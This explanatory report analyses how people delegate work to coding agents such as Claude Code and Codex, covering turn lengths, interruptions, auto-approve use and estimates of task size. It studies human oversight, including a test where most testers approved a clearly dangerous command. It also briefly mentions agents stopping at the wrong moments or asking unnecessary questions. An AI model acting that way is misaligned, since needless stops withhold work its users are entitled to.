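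People in low-use countries were more likely to delegate complete tasks, even after Appel and colleagues adjusted for the mix of tasks. That mix varies by country, and coding made up over half of use in India but only about a third worldwide. The adjustment can't remove every difference in the work, because one category can cover both a small bug fix and the overhaul of a large program. But smaller requests don't seem to explain the difference, since in the November 2025 data, people in countries with lower use per person brought longer tasks on average and gave Claude more autonomy.

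People in poorer countries automate more, and better models can't explain why. People in richer countries can more easily pay for the strongest models, so if anything they should delegate more. Anthropic cites a possible explanation from the International Monetary Fund that workers in poorer countries may have less access to the skills and infrastructure that let AI support their work instead of replacing it. Early adopters in those countries also tend to be technical users with specific tasks in mind.

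Beliefs about AI may also play a part. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users for the June 2026 report, those in high-income countries thought AI could do a smaller share of their work, by about 10 percentage points. Across the whole survey, people who automated more also thought AI could do more of their work. Anthropic points out that people may delegate because they already believe AI can do the job, or may believe it because they have delegated and seen the results.

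## How long agents work before a person steps in

A directive label records that a user handed over a task, but not how long the agent worked alone. For coding agents, companies can measure that time from timestamps, without using a language model to judge the transcript. If better models get further before they need help, people should step in later than they used to.

In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic measured how long every turn in Claude Code lasted, from when Claude began work on a message until it finished, it asked a question, or the user interrupted.

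### What affects the length of a turn

The same task can take an agent more or less time depending on how it is run. Suppose a turn lasts 40 minutes, with the model spending 30 producing text and code and the computer spending 10 running tests. If the model produces output 2.5 times as fast, as it does in a mode that Anthropic released for Claude Opus 4.6, the turn takes 22 minutes. If the agent instead splits the model's share evenly among three subagents, which are helpers that work in parallel, the turn takes about 20 minutes. If the model works at its original speed without subagents but the tests take 40 minutes, the turn takes 70 minutes.

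*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions, the agent passed at least one task to a subagent. Such delegation could make turns shorter even as tasks get larger.

Waiting makes agents' turns longer. *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) describes a night in which Claude Code agents built 11 features of a phone app, one after another, over 14.6 hours. The model was working for only 26% of that time, and the rest included builds, tests and idle time between turns. The figures come from one developer's project, and the AI that sorted the time into categories misplaced about 10% of it by its own estimate.

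Product settings can also keep an agent working. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day*, a consultancy's analysis of its own logs, describes a "goal mode" in Codex that restarts the model 0.03 seconds after each turn ends, so an agent waiting for a slow process checks on it repeatedly. The mode was used in 52 of the firm's 3,808 sessions, which accounted for half of the text the models read.

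Permission requests also complicate the measurement of turn length. If the measured time includes waiting for the user to answer a request, a slow reply lengthens the turn and auto-approve shortens it.

Counting actions instead of minutes removes the effects of speed and waiting. In the later Claude Code study, Anthropic found that each message led to about five actions when the user appeared to be a novice at the task and about 12 when the user appeared to be an expert. Claude took about eight actions per message when users made most of the decisions about how to do the work, and about 16 when Claude made most of the decisions about what to do. The number of actions an agent takes per message therefore depends heavily on the user.

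### One turn in a thousand

Anthropic put the median length of a Claude Code turn at around 45 seconds, and it stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It has declined somewhat since mid-January, and Anthropic put it at about 42 minutes in February.

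At four turns per session, one turn in a thousand is about one turn in every 250 sessions. The 99.9th percentile shows that some people leave agents alone for that long. It does not describe a typical user, and a small group of heavy users could account for most of the turns above it. The longest turns are also likely to include slow tests and stuck programs, so some of the increase may be extra waiting.

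A percentile this extreme is also sensitive to new users. Anthropic suggested two reasons for the decline after mid-January. The number of Claude Code users had doubled by mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have switched from hobby projects to narrower work tasks.

The growth in users could explain the whole decline. If the number of turns doubled and none of the new turns were long, the longest 0.1% would be what used to be the longest 0.2%, so the 99.9th percentile would fall to the old 99.8th. The drop in minutes depends on how quickly turns become rarer as they get longer. Jellyfish Research reports a 99th percentile of 27 minutes and a 99.9th of 94 minutes for Claude Code. If long turns become rarer at the same rate in Anthropic's data, doubling the number of turns this way would lower a 99.9th percentile of 45 minutes to about 31 minutes. The actual decline was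 much smaller, perhaps because new users have fewer turns each or because some of their turns are long too.

Anthropic says the user base grew rapidly throughout the study, so new users probably lowered the figure in the autumn too. If so, the frequency of long turns rose more among established users than among users overall.

Two sets of data from outside Anthropic also show short typical turns and a long tail:

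| Source | Period | Median | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all interactive Claude Code use | October 2025 to January 2026 | About 45 seconds | Under 25 minutes, rising to over 45 |
| Jellyfish Research, customers' Claude Code use | Spring 2026 | 1 minute | 94 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues, Claude Code sessions in public projects | January to September 2026 | About 20 seconds | 55 minutes |

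The Jellyfish figures come from a vendor that sells software for tracking engineering teams' work, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its method also produces longer times because it counts idle gaps within a turn and adds a minute to each turn, so no result can be shorter than one minute. Jellyfish labels the distribution as session lengths, although its separate chart of turns shows similar values at the 99.9th percentile.

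In a small sample of the longest turns, Jellyfish found one agent that had run for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process, and another that was just checking something every ten minutes. Still, the longest 0.1% of turns produced about 20 times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) per turn as the shortest 90%.

Baumann and colleagues have the longest series, covering nine months, and describe median turn length as stable and the longest turns as fluctuating. Much stronger models came out during that period, so the longest turns should have kept getting longer if they closely tracked ability. The sample is unusual, since developers had to opt in and about 16% of sessions came from the company that makes the logging tool. Still, the lack of a clear rise is a reason to doubt that turn length is a good measure of capability.

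### Can a better model produce a smooth rise?

Anthropic took the lack of sharp jumps at model launches as a sign that capability wasn't the only cause. It suggested that experienced users were gaining trust, people were attempting more ambitious tasks and the product was improving. It also concluded that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them.

Users' gradual discovery of a better model could also smooth the curve, but it would have to be slow enough to produce a steady rise lasting more than three months. The averaging in Anthropic's chart can't explain a rise that long, because a seven-day average spreads a sudden jump over only a week.

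If users switched gradually from an old model to a new one over three months, a sudden improvement in the model could look like a smooth rise in turn length. Suppose the new model doubles the length of long turns, the 99.9th percentile starts at 25 minutes, and turns become rarer with length at the same rate as in the Jellyfish data. The 99.9th percentile across all turns would then be about 33 minutes when a quarter of turns use the new model, 39 minutes at half, 45 at three quarters, and 50 once everyone has switched.

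People probably switch to new models faster than that. In the chat data, most of the conversations Anthropic sampled within 11 days of the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet already used that model. It is more plausible that people are slow to change what they ask for. A developer might use a new model on its first day but keep giving it ten-minute jobs, and try an hour-long one only after weeks of good results. The delay would then come from the user, even though the longer job was possible only because the model had improved.

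Product updates could produce the same curve without any change in the model. Anthropic says the efficiency of Claude Code "improves daily". Many small, unannounced changes, such as better error handling or fewer unnecessary stops, would add up to a gradual increase. An update that made the agent faster could also hide a jump in turn length at a model launch by shortening turns just as people began to attempt longer tasks.

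The smoothness of the curve is therefore weak evidence either way. Anthropic's narrower conclusion, that capability was not the only cause, is probably right. But the main reason to believe it is that the users and the product were also changing, which doesn't depend on the shape of the curve.

Plotting a separate curve for each model, as Jellyfish Research did, would be more informative. The 99.9th percentile of turn length for Opus 4.6 stayed around 70 to 100 minutes. For Opus 4.7, it began lower in mid-March 2026, climbed above 150 minutes during early adoption, and settled near 90 by late April. The length of the longest turns can evidently change within weeks of a new model's release, which somewhat supports Anthropic's assumption that launches should be visible in the data.

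Jellyfish concludes that new models are increasing the time agents can run. Its figures support this only for the first few weeks, because the later figure of 90 minutes is well within the older model's range. The early peak may have occurred because enthusiasts saved their biggest jobs for the new model. It may also be partly noise, since a one-in-a-thousand figure is unreliable when few people are using a model.

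Latent Space, an AI newsletter, saw a similar launch effect in Anthropic's chart, with the longest turns getting longer again when Opus 4.6 came out. Anthropic mentions only the decline since mid-January. It published the study about two weeks after the launch, and a rebound over so short a period could easily have another cause. The launch's effect would also be hard to separate from that of growth in users.

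### Why agents stop and why people interrupt them

A turn can end for reasons that have little to do with the model's ability. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
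| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords, tokens or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

A stronger model might need fewer corrections and might find test results without asking. But it can't supply a password it hasn't been given, and it can't always know which of two reasonable designs the user prefers. Requests for access or approval make up 23% of Claude's stops, and a company could eliminate many of them by changing permissions. Users can prevent other stops by writing clearer requests.

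On harder tasks, Claude asked for clarification more often and people interrupted it more often. Claude's requests rose faster than the interruptions, and were more than twice as frequent on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic sees this as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but cautions that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before changing anything, may also affect the results.

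Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous. A model that was better at noticing ambiguity would stop to ask more often, so its turns could become shorter even though it was more capable, and judging it by turn length alone would make it seem less capable.

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann and colleagues found a different balance between questions and interruptions. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The two studies may have counted questions differently. The paper's example of a clarification is a call to a tool for asking the user questions, and a count of those calls would miss questions that Claude asked in an ordinary reply.

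Their data also show how much the product affects interruptions. Leaving Plan Mode made up only 0.1% of all tool calls but was the last call before 14.7% of interruptions. In those cases, the agent had just finished its plan and the user stepped in before it could change any code. These interruptions are quick reviews at a natural checkpoint, which is very different from stopping an agent that has gone wrong halfway through a job.

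Most corrections come after the agent has stopped. Users pushed back on the previous result in about 46% of their messages, for instance by reporting that a fix didn't work, so a long uninterrupted turn may still end with the user rejecting the work. The rates of questions, interruptions and pushback all stayed fairly stable between January and September 2026, even as the share of sessions in which agents wrote nearly all of the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50%.

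On the API, supervision appears to decrease as tasks get harder. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls for minimal-complexity tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% for high-complexity tasks, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). Both figures are upper bounds because Claude, which labeled the calls, sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. For example, it could mistake a message that an agent was moderating for one from a person directing the agent. When Anthropic checked the labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement.

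Anthropic suggests that approving every step is impractical when a task has many steps, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. The higher rate of questions per turn in Claude Code is compatible with less human involvement per tool call, since a difficult job might include two questions to the user and 200 tool calls. The API also carries automated work that nobody is watching.

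The gap between 87% and 67% is between tasks in the same period, so it can't show that models improved. Because of this gap, though, a change in the mix of tasks could look like a change in trust. If these were the only two kinds of task and complex ones grew from 10% to 30% of calls, overall human involvement would fall from 85% to 81%, even if people supervised each kind exactly as before.

### Adding up the hours of several agents

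People can also delegate more by running several agents at once. Johnston and colleagues measured how many Codex agents each user ran at once in the week before 11 June 2026, counting two agents as simultaneous if turns in different threads overlapped by at least 30 seconds. About 64% of individual users and 67% of organisational users never ran two at once, and most of the others peaked at two. Among OpenAI's own staff, 10.7% never ran more than one at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point.

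These figures are peaks, so a single busy minute can set a user's figure for the week. Averages better reflect normal practice. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. While at least one session was active, the heaviest user averaged 2.32 agents, not counting subagents. The other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52, so even in this group of AI specialists, most people were usually directing one agent.

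Johnston and colleagues also added up how long each person's agents ran in a day. The median OpenAI employee had 2.5 hours of agent activity on 11 June. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours a day, 88% more than in early April. The 99th percentile was much lower outside the company, but it also rose by about 25% for organisational users and 50% for individuals.

Three agents running around the clock would be enough to reach that 71-hour total, as would nine agents running through an eight-hour day, or 142 half-hour turns that each begin with new instructions from a person. A rise in the total can come from longer turns, more turns or more agents, but only longer turns would mean that agents were working longer on their own.

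The measured time also includes some waiting. Johnston and colleagues count any gap of up to 30 minutes between the model's responses, so an agent that waits 25 minutes for a test to finish counts as active throughout. They remove longer gaps, when the agent is often paused or waiting for the user, and exclude scripts that run without a person in the conversation.

Model capability is unlikely to explain such large differences between the groups. OpenAI's staff may get new models early, but outside users can also choose strong ones. Staff also have no usage limits, share advice and attend training sessions. Johnston and colleagues argue that if capability alone determined use, people with access to the same model would use it in similar ways. Running several agents may also lengthen each agent's turns, since a person watching five agents will be slower to notice that one is stuck.

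Later figures from OpenAI have the same limitation. By September 2026, its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this measures running time, not discoveries or productivity. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) tracks the researchers' use by what it would cost at API prices, which depends on the number of agents, how much each one does and how expensive its model is. A researcher with three agents running all day would roughly match the 3.1 figure even if each stopped every ten minutes for new instructions.

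## How large and difficult the requested tasks are

An agent may run for an hour because its task is large or because its tests are slow, so researchers also estimate the size of the task itself. They ask a language model how long a skilled person would need to do it or what a freelancer would charge, sort sessions by type of work, or measure how much text goes to the model.

### How long a person would need

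Nobody timed people doing the jobs that users give to Claude or Codex, so estimates of human-equivalent time come from a labelling model that reads a record of each job. Studies differ in what they have the model estimate. Johnston and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, how many minutes of hands-on work an experienced human would need to complete what the user requested. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) uses Claude's estimates for the tasks that the assistant had done in a chat. METR's (2026) study of its own staff counted only work that the user seemed to accept. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the human-equivalent time for code changes that had been accepted into the public code of Codex.

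An agent's failed attempt to rebuild a billing system might count as weeks of work under the Codex method and as zero under METR's.

The groups also checked their estimates against different things:

| Study | Compared the estimates with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Recorded times for 1,000 software tickets | Rank correlation of 0.44; developers' own forecasts reached 0.50 |
| Johnston and colleagues | The five fastest solvers of each of 1,000 contest problems | Correlation of 0.65 |
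| METR | 34 estimates by its staff | Usually within a factor of two to three; correlation of 0.83 on a log scale |
| Epoch AI | Each other, using three different models | Correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 on a log scale, but the highest estimate was typically 2.5 times the lowest |

Only Anthropic used recorded times for ordinary work. The test was hard because Claude saw only each ticket's title and description, while the developers knew the code. Claude ranked the tickets by how long they took almost as well as the developers did. It did worse on a log-scale correlation, which also reflects how far apart the times are, scoring 0.46 against the developers' 0.67.

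METR's 0.83 looks better than either, but it comes from comparing estimates with its staff's own estimates of how long the jobs would have taken them. Nobody did the jobs by hand to check. The contest problems in the Codex check have actual solving times, but such contests usually last only two or three hours.

Errors matter less for a trend if they stay the same over time. Anthropic and METR both found that the models' time estimates tended to be too high, which wouldn't affect a percentage change if every estimate were too high by the same factor. But Claude overestimated the time for short tickets and underestimated it for long ones, so its estimates were closer together than the real times. If the same is true of usage data, tasks have grown by more than the estimates have.

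The choice of average can affect the estimate as much as the model's errors do. In November 2025, Anthropic calculated from 100,000 chats that the average task would take a person 1.4 hours. Its January 2026 report gave 3.1 hours for tasks in chat. For the lower figure, Anthropic took the median within each type of task before averaging, which probably removed much of the influence of very long tasks. Changing the wording of the question made less difference. When Anthropic tried several versions on 1,800 conversations, the answers correlated at 0.89 to 0.93.

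Even a perfect estimate of human time would not measure difficulty. Translating a long manual might take a person two weeks, but a fairly old model could do it one page at a time. If a product update let people upload the whole manual at once, the largest requests would become much larger even if the model had not improved.

### Codex users and eight-hour requests

Johnston and colleagues found a steep rise in the share of individual Codex users who sent at least one large request in a month:

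| Estimated human time | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30 minutes | – | 80.6% |
| More than one hour | 35.4% | 70.2% |
| More than eight hours | 2.1% | 25.6% |

The eight-hour share grew about twelvefold from December. The paper's abstract gives a nearly tenfold increase since the start of the year. The 30-minute figure comes from OpenAI's summary of the study, *How agents are transforming work* (2026), which cautions that the thresholds are "directional rather than exact".

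The share of users who send at least one large request rises as people use AI more, even if the requests don't get larger. Suppose 1% of requests are for eight-hour jobs. Someone who sends 10 requests in a month has a 9.6% chance of sending at least one that large (1 − 0.99¹⁰), while someone who sends 30 has a 26% chance.

Johnston and colleagues don't adjust for the number of requests per user. They also report the share of individual turns above each threshold, which more requests per user wouldn't raise by themselves. However, they report this share only for May 2026, so it can't show a trend.

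Comparing the two thresholds still limits how much of the rise extra use can explain. If every user sent the same number of requests and every request had the same chance of being large, users would have to send 2.8 times as many requests in May as in December to produce the rise in the one-hour share, but about 14 times as many to produce the rise in the eight-hour share. A 2.8-fold increase would have brought the eight-hour share to about 6%, not 25.6%.

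The explanation still fails if users differ from one another. If every user's number of requests grows by the same factor and the mix of sizes stays the same, the share of users with at least one large request can't grow by more than that factor. Use would still have to grow at least twelvefold to account for the increase.

That seems unlikely in five months. Among the heaviest individual users, daily running time rose by about 50% between early April and mid-June. At that pace, it would have less than tripled from December to May. Running time is only a rough proxy for the number of requests, but it is the closest available. If requests per user tripled, the chance that any one request was an eight-hour job must still have risen more than fourfold. Extra use alone, however, could explain the whole rise in the one-hour share. The eight-hour figure is therefore better evidence that people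 are handing over larger tasks, although the twelvefold rise probably overstates the change.

The data for February and March are partial. If these months cover fewer days, users had fewer chances to cross a threshold, so their figures may be too low. This doesn't affect the comparison between December and May.

The more requests a user sends, the more likely the labelling model is to count that user by mistake. If it wrongly puts one small request in 200 above eight hours, a user who sends 60 requests has a 26% chance of being wrongly counted. The 25.6% figure could therefore be quite inaccurate. The growth is harder to explain with such errors, because the same error rate would also have inflated December's figure, which was only 2.1%.

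People can also make larger requests without giving Codex any more work. A developer who used to send eight one-hour requests might now put the whole job into one message. Johnston and colleagues found that the first turn in a thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work, so users seem to describe the main job first and then ask for adjustments. The theory of chains predicts that users will combine requests this way when models improve, since they no longer have to check each step. But users could also learn to do it with the same model, by writing better plans or copying a colleague's instructions.

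### When the labelling model changes

To estimate the size of merged code changes, Epoch AI used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and took the median estimate. The three models agreed closely on which changes were larger, but the highest estimate was typically 2.5 times the lowest. One model could therefore estimate eight hours for a change that another put at just over three.

Such a gap can greatly change the share of users above a threshold. Suppose users' largest requests follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, fitted to the two Codex figures for December. A labelling model that gave estimates 2.5 times as high would put 64% of users above one hour instead of 35%, and 10% above eight hours instead of 2%. Switching labelling models between December and May could therefore have produced most of the measured rise in the one-hour share and about a third of the rise in the eight-hour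 share.

Johnston and colleagues describe using a single model and prompt, so a change in either shouldn't be a problem within their data, but it would be for anyone comparing Codex figures with another company's estimates.

Changing a model's settings seems to affect the estimates much less than changing the model. Epoch AI repeated its estimates for 20 code changes with more reasoning, and the median estimate changed by about 10%. Only one of the 20 moved into a different size band, after its estimate rose from 5.5 hours to 6. Giving the models the full code change and tools for reading files made almost no further difference.

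Even with the same labelling model, the standard can shift because the transcripts change. A newer agent may respond to the same request with more tests and a ten-page design document, and the labelling model could overestimate the size of the job because of the extra output. To avoid this, METR told its labelling model to estimate the time needed to arrive at a design, not to write all the documentation. It also excluded time spent setting up agents and fixing trivial bugs that an experienced engineer wouldn't have introduced.

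### What a freelancer would charge

In its study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic used a model to estimate the size of each job by what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace. It calibrated the estimates against a public dataset of job postings. The estimated value of the average session rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026.

The estimates are rough. Anthropic describes the match between a session and a job posting as fuzzy, and it places more weight on changes over time than on the dollar amounts, since any consistent bias cancels out. It also reports that its classifiers agree with a strong reference model on most sessions. This suggests the classifiers are consistent, but it doesn't show that their estimates match what freelancers actually charge.

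The value of the average session rose within each of the main types of work, by about 43% for building software, 34% for operating it (which includes deploying, configuring and monitoring it) and 32% for fixing it. A shift from bug fixing to better-paid kinds of work therefore can't be the only reason the overall average rose.

Fixing fell from 33% to 19% of sessions, which probably had only a modest effect on the average value of a session. If every other session were worth twice as much as a fixing session, that fall alone would raise the average by roughly 8%.

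The overall rise was also smaller than the rise in any of those three types, which together made up about two thirds of sessions. Either the remaining work gained less, or people moved towards cheaper kinds of work. Such a shift is plausible because the combined share of writing and data analysis roughly doubled.

The rise within each type has several other possible explanations. "Building" can mean adding a button or writing an entire accounting system, so the mix of jobs within the category may have changed. The mix of users may have changed too. Outside software, the fastest-growing groups in the sample were managers, salespeople and lawyers, and if their work has higher hourly rates, the value per session could rise without any increase in hours. Existing users were also gaining experience while Anthropic updated the product. If an update made long sessions easier to continue, people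 might do two jobs in one session that they would previously have done separately, which would also raise the value per session.

A 27% rise is much smaller than the twelvefold rise in the share of Codex users with eight-hour requests. This is partly because the 27% describes an average session, while the Codex figure describes each user's largest request in a month, but that can't explain the whole difference. On the bell curve fitted to December's Codex figures, making every request 27% larger would raise the eight-hour share only from 2.1% to about 3.3%. Codex users' largest requests must have grown much more than Claude Code's average session, perhaps partly because users were sending more requests.

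### From repairs to new work

The fall in fixing could mean that agents make fewer mistakes, or correct them before they stop, so people start fewer sessions to repair broken code. Over the same months, operating software grew from 14% to 21% of sessions, and writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%.

The later fall in the share of fixing in Claude Code is some evidence that people needed fewer repairs. It is somewhat better evidence than the similar shift from debugging to creating programs in chat data earlier in 2025, because programmers using chat might have taken their debugging to coding agents. That move would have increased the share of fixing in Claude Code.

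This still doesn't show that the model was responsible for the smaller share of fixing. A product that runs tests automatically would also catch more bugs within the original session. The influx of people from other occupations could have reduced that share too, since someone who uses Claude Code to write reports has little code to repair.

The way Anthropic labels sessions may also have contributed. Each session gets one label for its main purpose, so a session spent building a program and then fixing it would probably count as building. If sessions became longer, more repairs would go uncounted. Anthropic's check against automatic logs can't settle this, because it shows whether code changed, not whether the change was a repair.

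Fixing software can be harder than building it. A fault that appears only when two processes run at the same time can take an expert days to find, while a simple website takes an afternoon to build. A shift from fixing to building suggests that people are using agents differently, but it doesn't by itself show that they are giving agents harder work.

### Why longer prompts are weak evidence

Prompt length is the easiest measure of size to collect because nobody has to read the prompt. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) measured it using records from OpenRouter, which passes requests to hundreds of models from different companies. The average prompt grew about fourfold, from around 1,500 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) in early 2024 to over 6,000 in late 2025. The average response grew from about 150 tokens to 400.

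Aubakirova and colleagues use prompt length as a proxy for task complexity. They had no access to the prompts' text, so they couldn't check whether longer prompts contained harder requests or just more material.

With a coding agent, most of that material doesn't come from the user. In the invoice example, the developer typed a sentence or two. The product added its own instructions, and each new call to the model also included the files and test results from earlier steps. If the first call contains 2,000 tokens and every step adds 1,000, the tenth call contains 11,000 and the average over the ten calls is 6,500, even though the developer made only one small request. A product that loads more files automatically would raise the average, and a search tool that finds the right file immediately would lower it.

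Much of the growth also came from a shift toward programming, which rose from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to over 50% late in the year. Programming prompts were three to four times as long as general ones and often exceeded 20,000 tokens, while prompts in other categories stayed fairly short. If programming prompts are four times as long as the rest and their share of requests rises from a tenth to half, the average prompt length nearly doubles, even if each type of prompt stays the same length.

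These category figures are approximate because they come from about 0.25% of prompts, and the software that assigned the categories read at most the first 1,000 characters of each. In a coding agent's prompt, those characters may well be the product's standard instructions.

Measuring individual calls can also make jobs look smaller than they are. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) counted each of Claude Code's API calls as a separate task, so a growing number of large coding jobs could appear in the data as many small tasks. Coding work moving to the API may also have affected what remained in chat, where use was getting simpler by February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*.

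### Requested work and finished work

The Codex estimates measure the size of the tasks users requested, whether or not they were completed. Appel and colleagues found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer, so growth in request size probably overstates growth in finished work. If the average request grows from two hours to four while the success rate falls from 60% to 40%, finished work per request rises by only a third, from 1.2 hours to 1.6. This calculation assumes that, within each period, longer requests are no more likely to fail than the average.

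METR tried to count only finished work by instructing its labelling model to assign zero minutes to rejected or abandoned tasks. But the model tended to count a task as successful when the user left without complaining. It also processed each transcript separately, so it couldn't detect when someone started a new session to retry a job that had failed in the last one. METR didn't directly test how well the model separated successes from failures.

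Merged code is stronger evidence that work was finished, because someone decided to accept it. Epoch AI estimated how many hours a human would need to produce everything that each of 41 core contributors to the Codex repository merged. The share of their working days with more than 24 hours of such work rose from 1.0% in the last quarter of 2025 to 8.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The share with at least 12 hours rose from 7.3% to 25.1%.

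These totals don't show that individual tasks got larger. A dozen two-hour changes merged in a day by an engineer with several agents would count as 24 hours under Epoch AI's method, the same as a single 24-hour change. The early figures also fluctuate. The 24-hour share was 2.0% in the second quarter of 2025, based on only 101 contributor-days, and then fell to 0.7%. The rise in 2026 is much larger than those fluctuations, and it shows that people accepted more AI-assisted work, not just that they asked for more.

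Some of that work might never have existed without AI. In eight finished jobs by one staff member, about 47% of the time estimated by METR's labelling model came from work that this person wouldn't otherwise have done. METR calls a job a "Cadillac task" if it would take a person a long time but has little value. Such tasks are a serious problem for estimates of productivity, because AI doesn't save anyone time by building a tool that nobody would otherwise have built. They are less of a problem for evidence of capability. If an agent builds a working tool that would have taken an engineer ten hours, it has shown that it can do the job, even if the tool has little value.

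## Users who learn to delegate

A developer who has used the same coding agent for six months may well give it bigger jobs than in the first week, even if the agent hasn't changed. Johnston and colleagues tracked the growth in Codex requests and noted that the models had improved over the period and that people had gained experience in assigning tasks, so the trend reflects both effects.

Companies can look for the effect of experience by comparing users with different tenure, meaning how long or for how many sessions they have used the product.

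### From approving steps to interrupting them

In Anthropic's autonomy study, people who had signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025 used full auto-approve about 20% of the time when they had fewer than 50 sessions, and over 40% of the time by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. If each session had four turns and interruptions were independent, experienced users would interrupt at least once in 31% of sessions, compared with 19% for the newer users.

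As users gain experience, they auto-approve more actions but also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's explanation is that they change how they supervise. In the invoice repair, a new user sees the agent ask to edit the wrong file and declines. The user doesn't need to interrupt, because the agent has already paused. An experienced user gives the agent more autonomy by letting it edit files without approval, but watches and stops it when it opens the wrong one.

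Anthropic mentions that experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, which need more human input however people supervise them. It also cautions that software is unusually easy to supervise this way, since a person can run the code and see whether it works. A lawyer checking a contract drafted by an agent may have to read all of it.

The people with 750 sessions are also unusually heavy users. Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone in this group who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, including weekends. People who use an agent that much may have wanted it to run by itself from the start.

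The most experienced users were also working with a stronger model, on average, than the newcomers they were compared with. Hardly anyone who signed up in late September could have completed 750 sessions before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November, while people were having their tenth sessions throughout the period. Some of what looks like learning may be a response to the stronger model.

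### Defaults and habits

Claude Code required approvals by default during the study, so most changes new users could make would count as granting more autonomy. If 40% of users had wanted auto-approve from the first day but half of them took months to find it, its use would have risen from 20% to 40% without anyone trusting the agent more. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the shift may come from users adjusting the product to their preferences.

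According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A user who reviews the plan and then approves every step has, in effect, already delegated the steps.

Some of this clicking is habit. Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and one permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers blocked it. The rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no reason to think the agent had become safer over the session, so they had probably just got used to approving. Similarly, in Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding were more likely to say they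 approved code they didn't fully understand.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, an automatic check reviews each action instead of the user. Newcomers who never change the settings now let the agent act without asking, so any comparison by tenure made after that date would start from a much higher level. Any further rise would be hard to compare with the earlier rise from 20% to 40%.

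### Experienced chat users hand over less

In ordinary chat, more experienced users delegate less. For its March 2026 report, Anthropic compared Claude.ai users who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-term users had fewer directive conversations and were more likely to refine something with Claude over several messages. They were also 7 percentage points more likely to use Claude for work, and each additional year since sign-up was associated with prompts that took almost one more year of schooling to understand.

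Anthropic had said the year before that experienced, sophisticated users might automate more. It now says the evidence suggests they automate less, at least in chat.

This can be reconciled with the Claude Code results. A person can stop approving every step and still steer the work over several messages. Experienced Claude Code users seem to do this, since they interrupt more. Some programmers who like to hand over complete jobs have probably also moved from chat to Claude Code, so chat's older accounts would include a larger share of people who prefer to collaborate.

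Longer-standing users got better results too. Claude rated their conversations successful about 5 percentage points more often. Anthropic used three regressions to check whether something other than experience explained the difference.

The first predicts success, coded as 1 or 0, from a single fact about the user, whether they signed up at least six months ago. Its coefficient is simply the difference between the two groups' success rates, which is the 5 points. The second regression adds a separate baseline, called a fixed effect, for each kind of task:

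success = baseline for the task + *b* × (1 if long tenure, 0 if not) + error.

Here *b* is the average gap between experienced and newer users who bring the same kind of task, such as valuing a company. It is about 3 points, or about 4 in the third regression, which also adjusts for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use.

An invented example shows how the gap can shrink from 5 percentage points to 3 when users are compared on tasks of the same difficulty. Newer users succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and bring equal numbers of each, so their overall success rate is 65%. Experienced users do 3 points better on both kinds, and 57% of their tasks are easy, so their overall rate is 70%. The other 2 points of the gap come from having more easy tasks.

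The real gap shrank in the same way, which suggests that experienced users' choice of tasks helped them, even though their prompts took more education to understand. Part of what users learn may be which tasks to give Claude, since a task that is hard for people isn't necessarily hard for Claude.

The third regression compares people who use the same models, so better models can't easily explain the remaining 4 points, but differences between the people still could. Those who signed up early may have been more technical from the start, and comparing them with others on the same kind of task doesn't remove that advantage.

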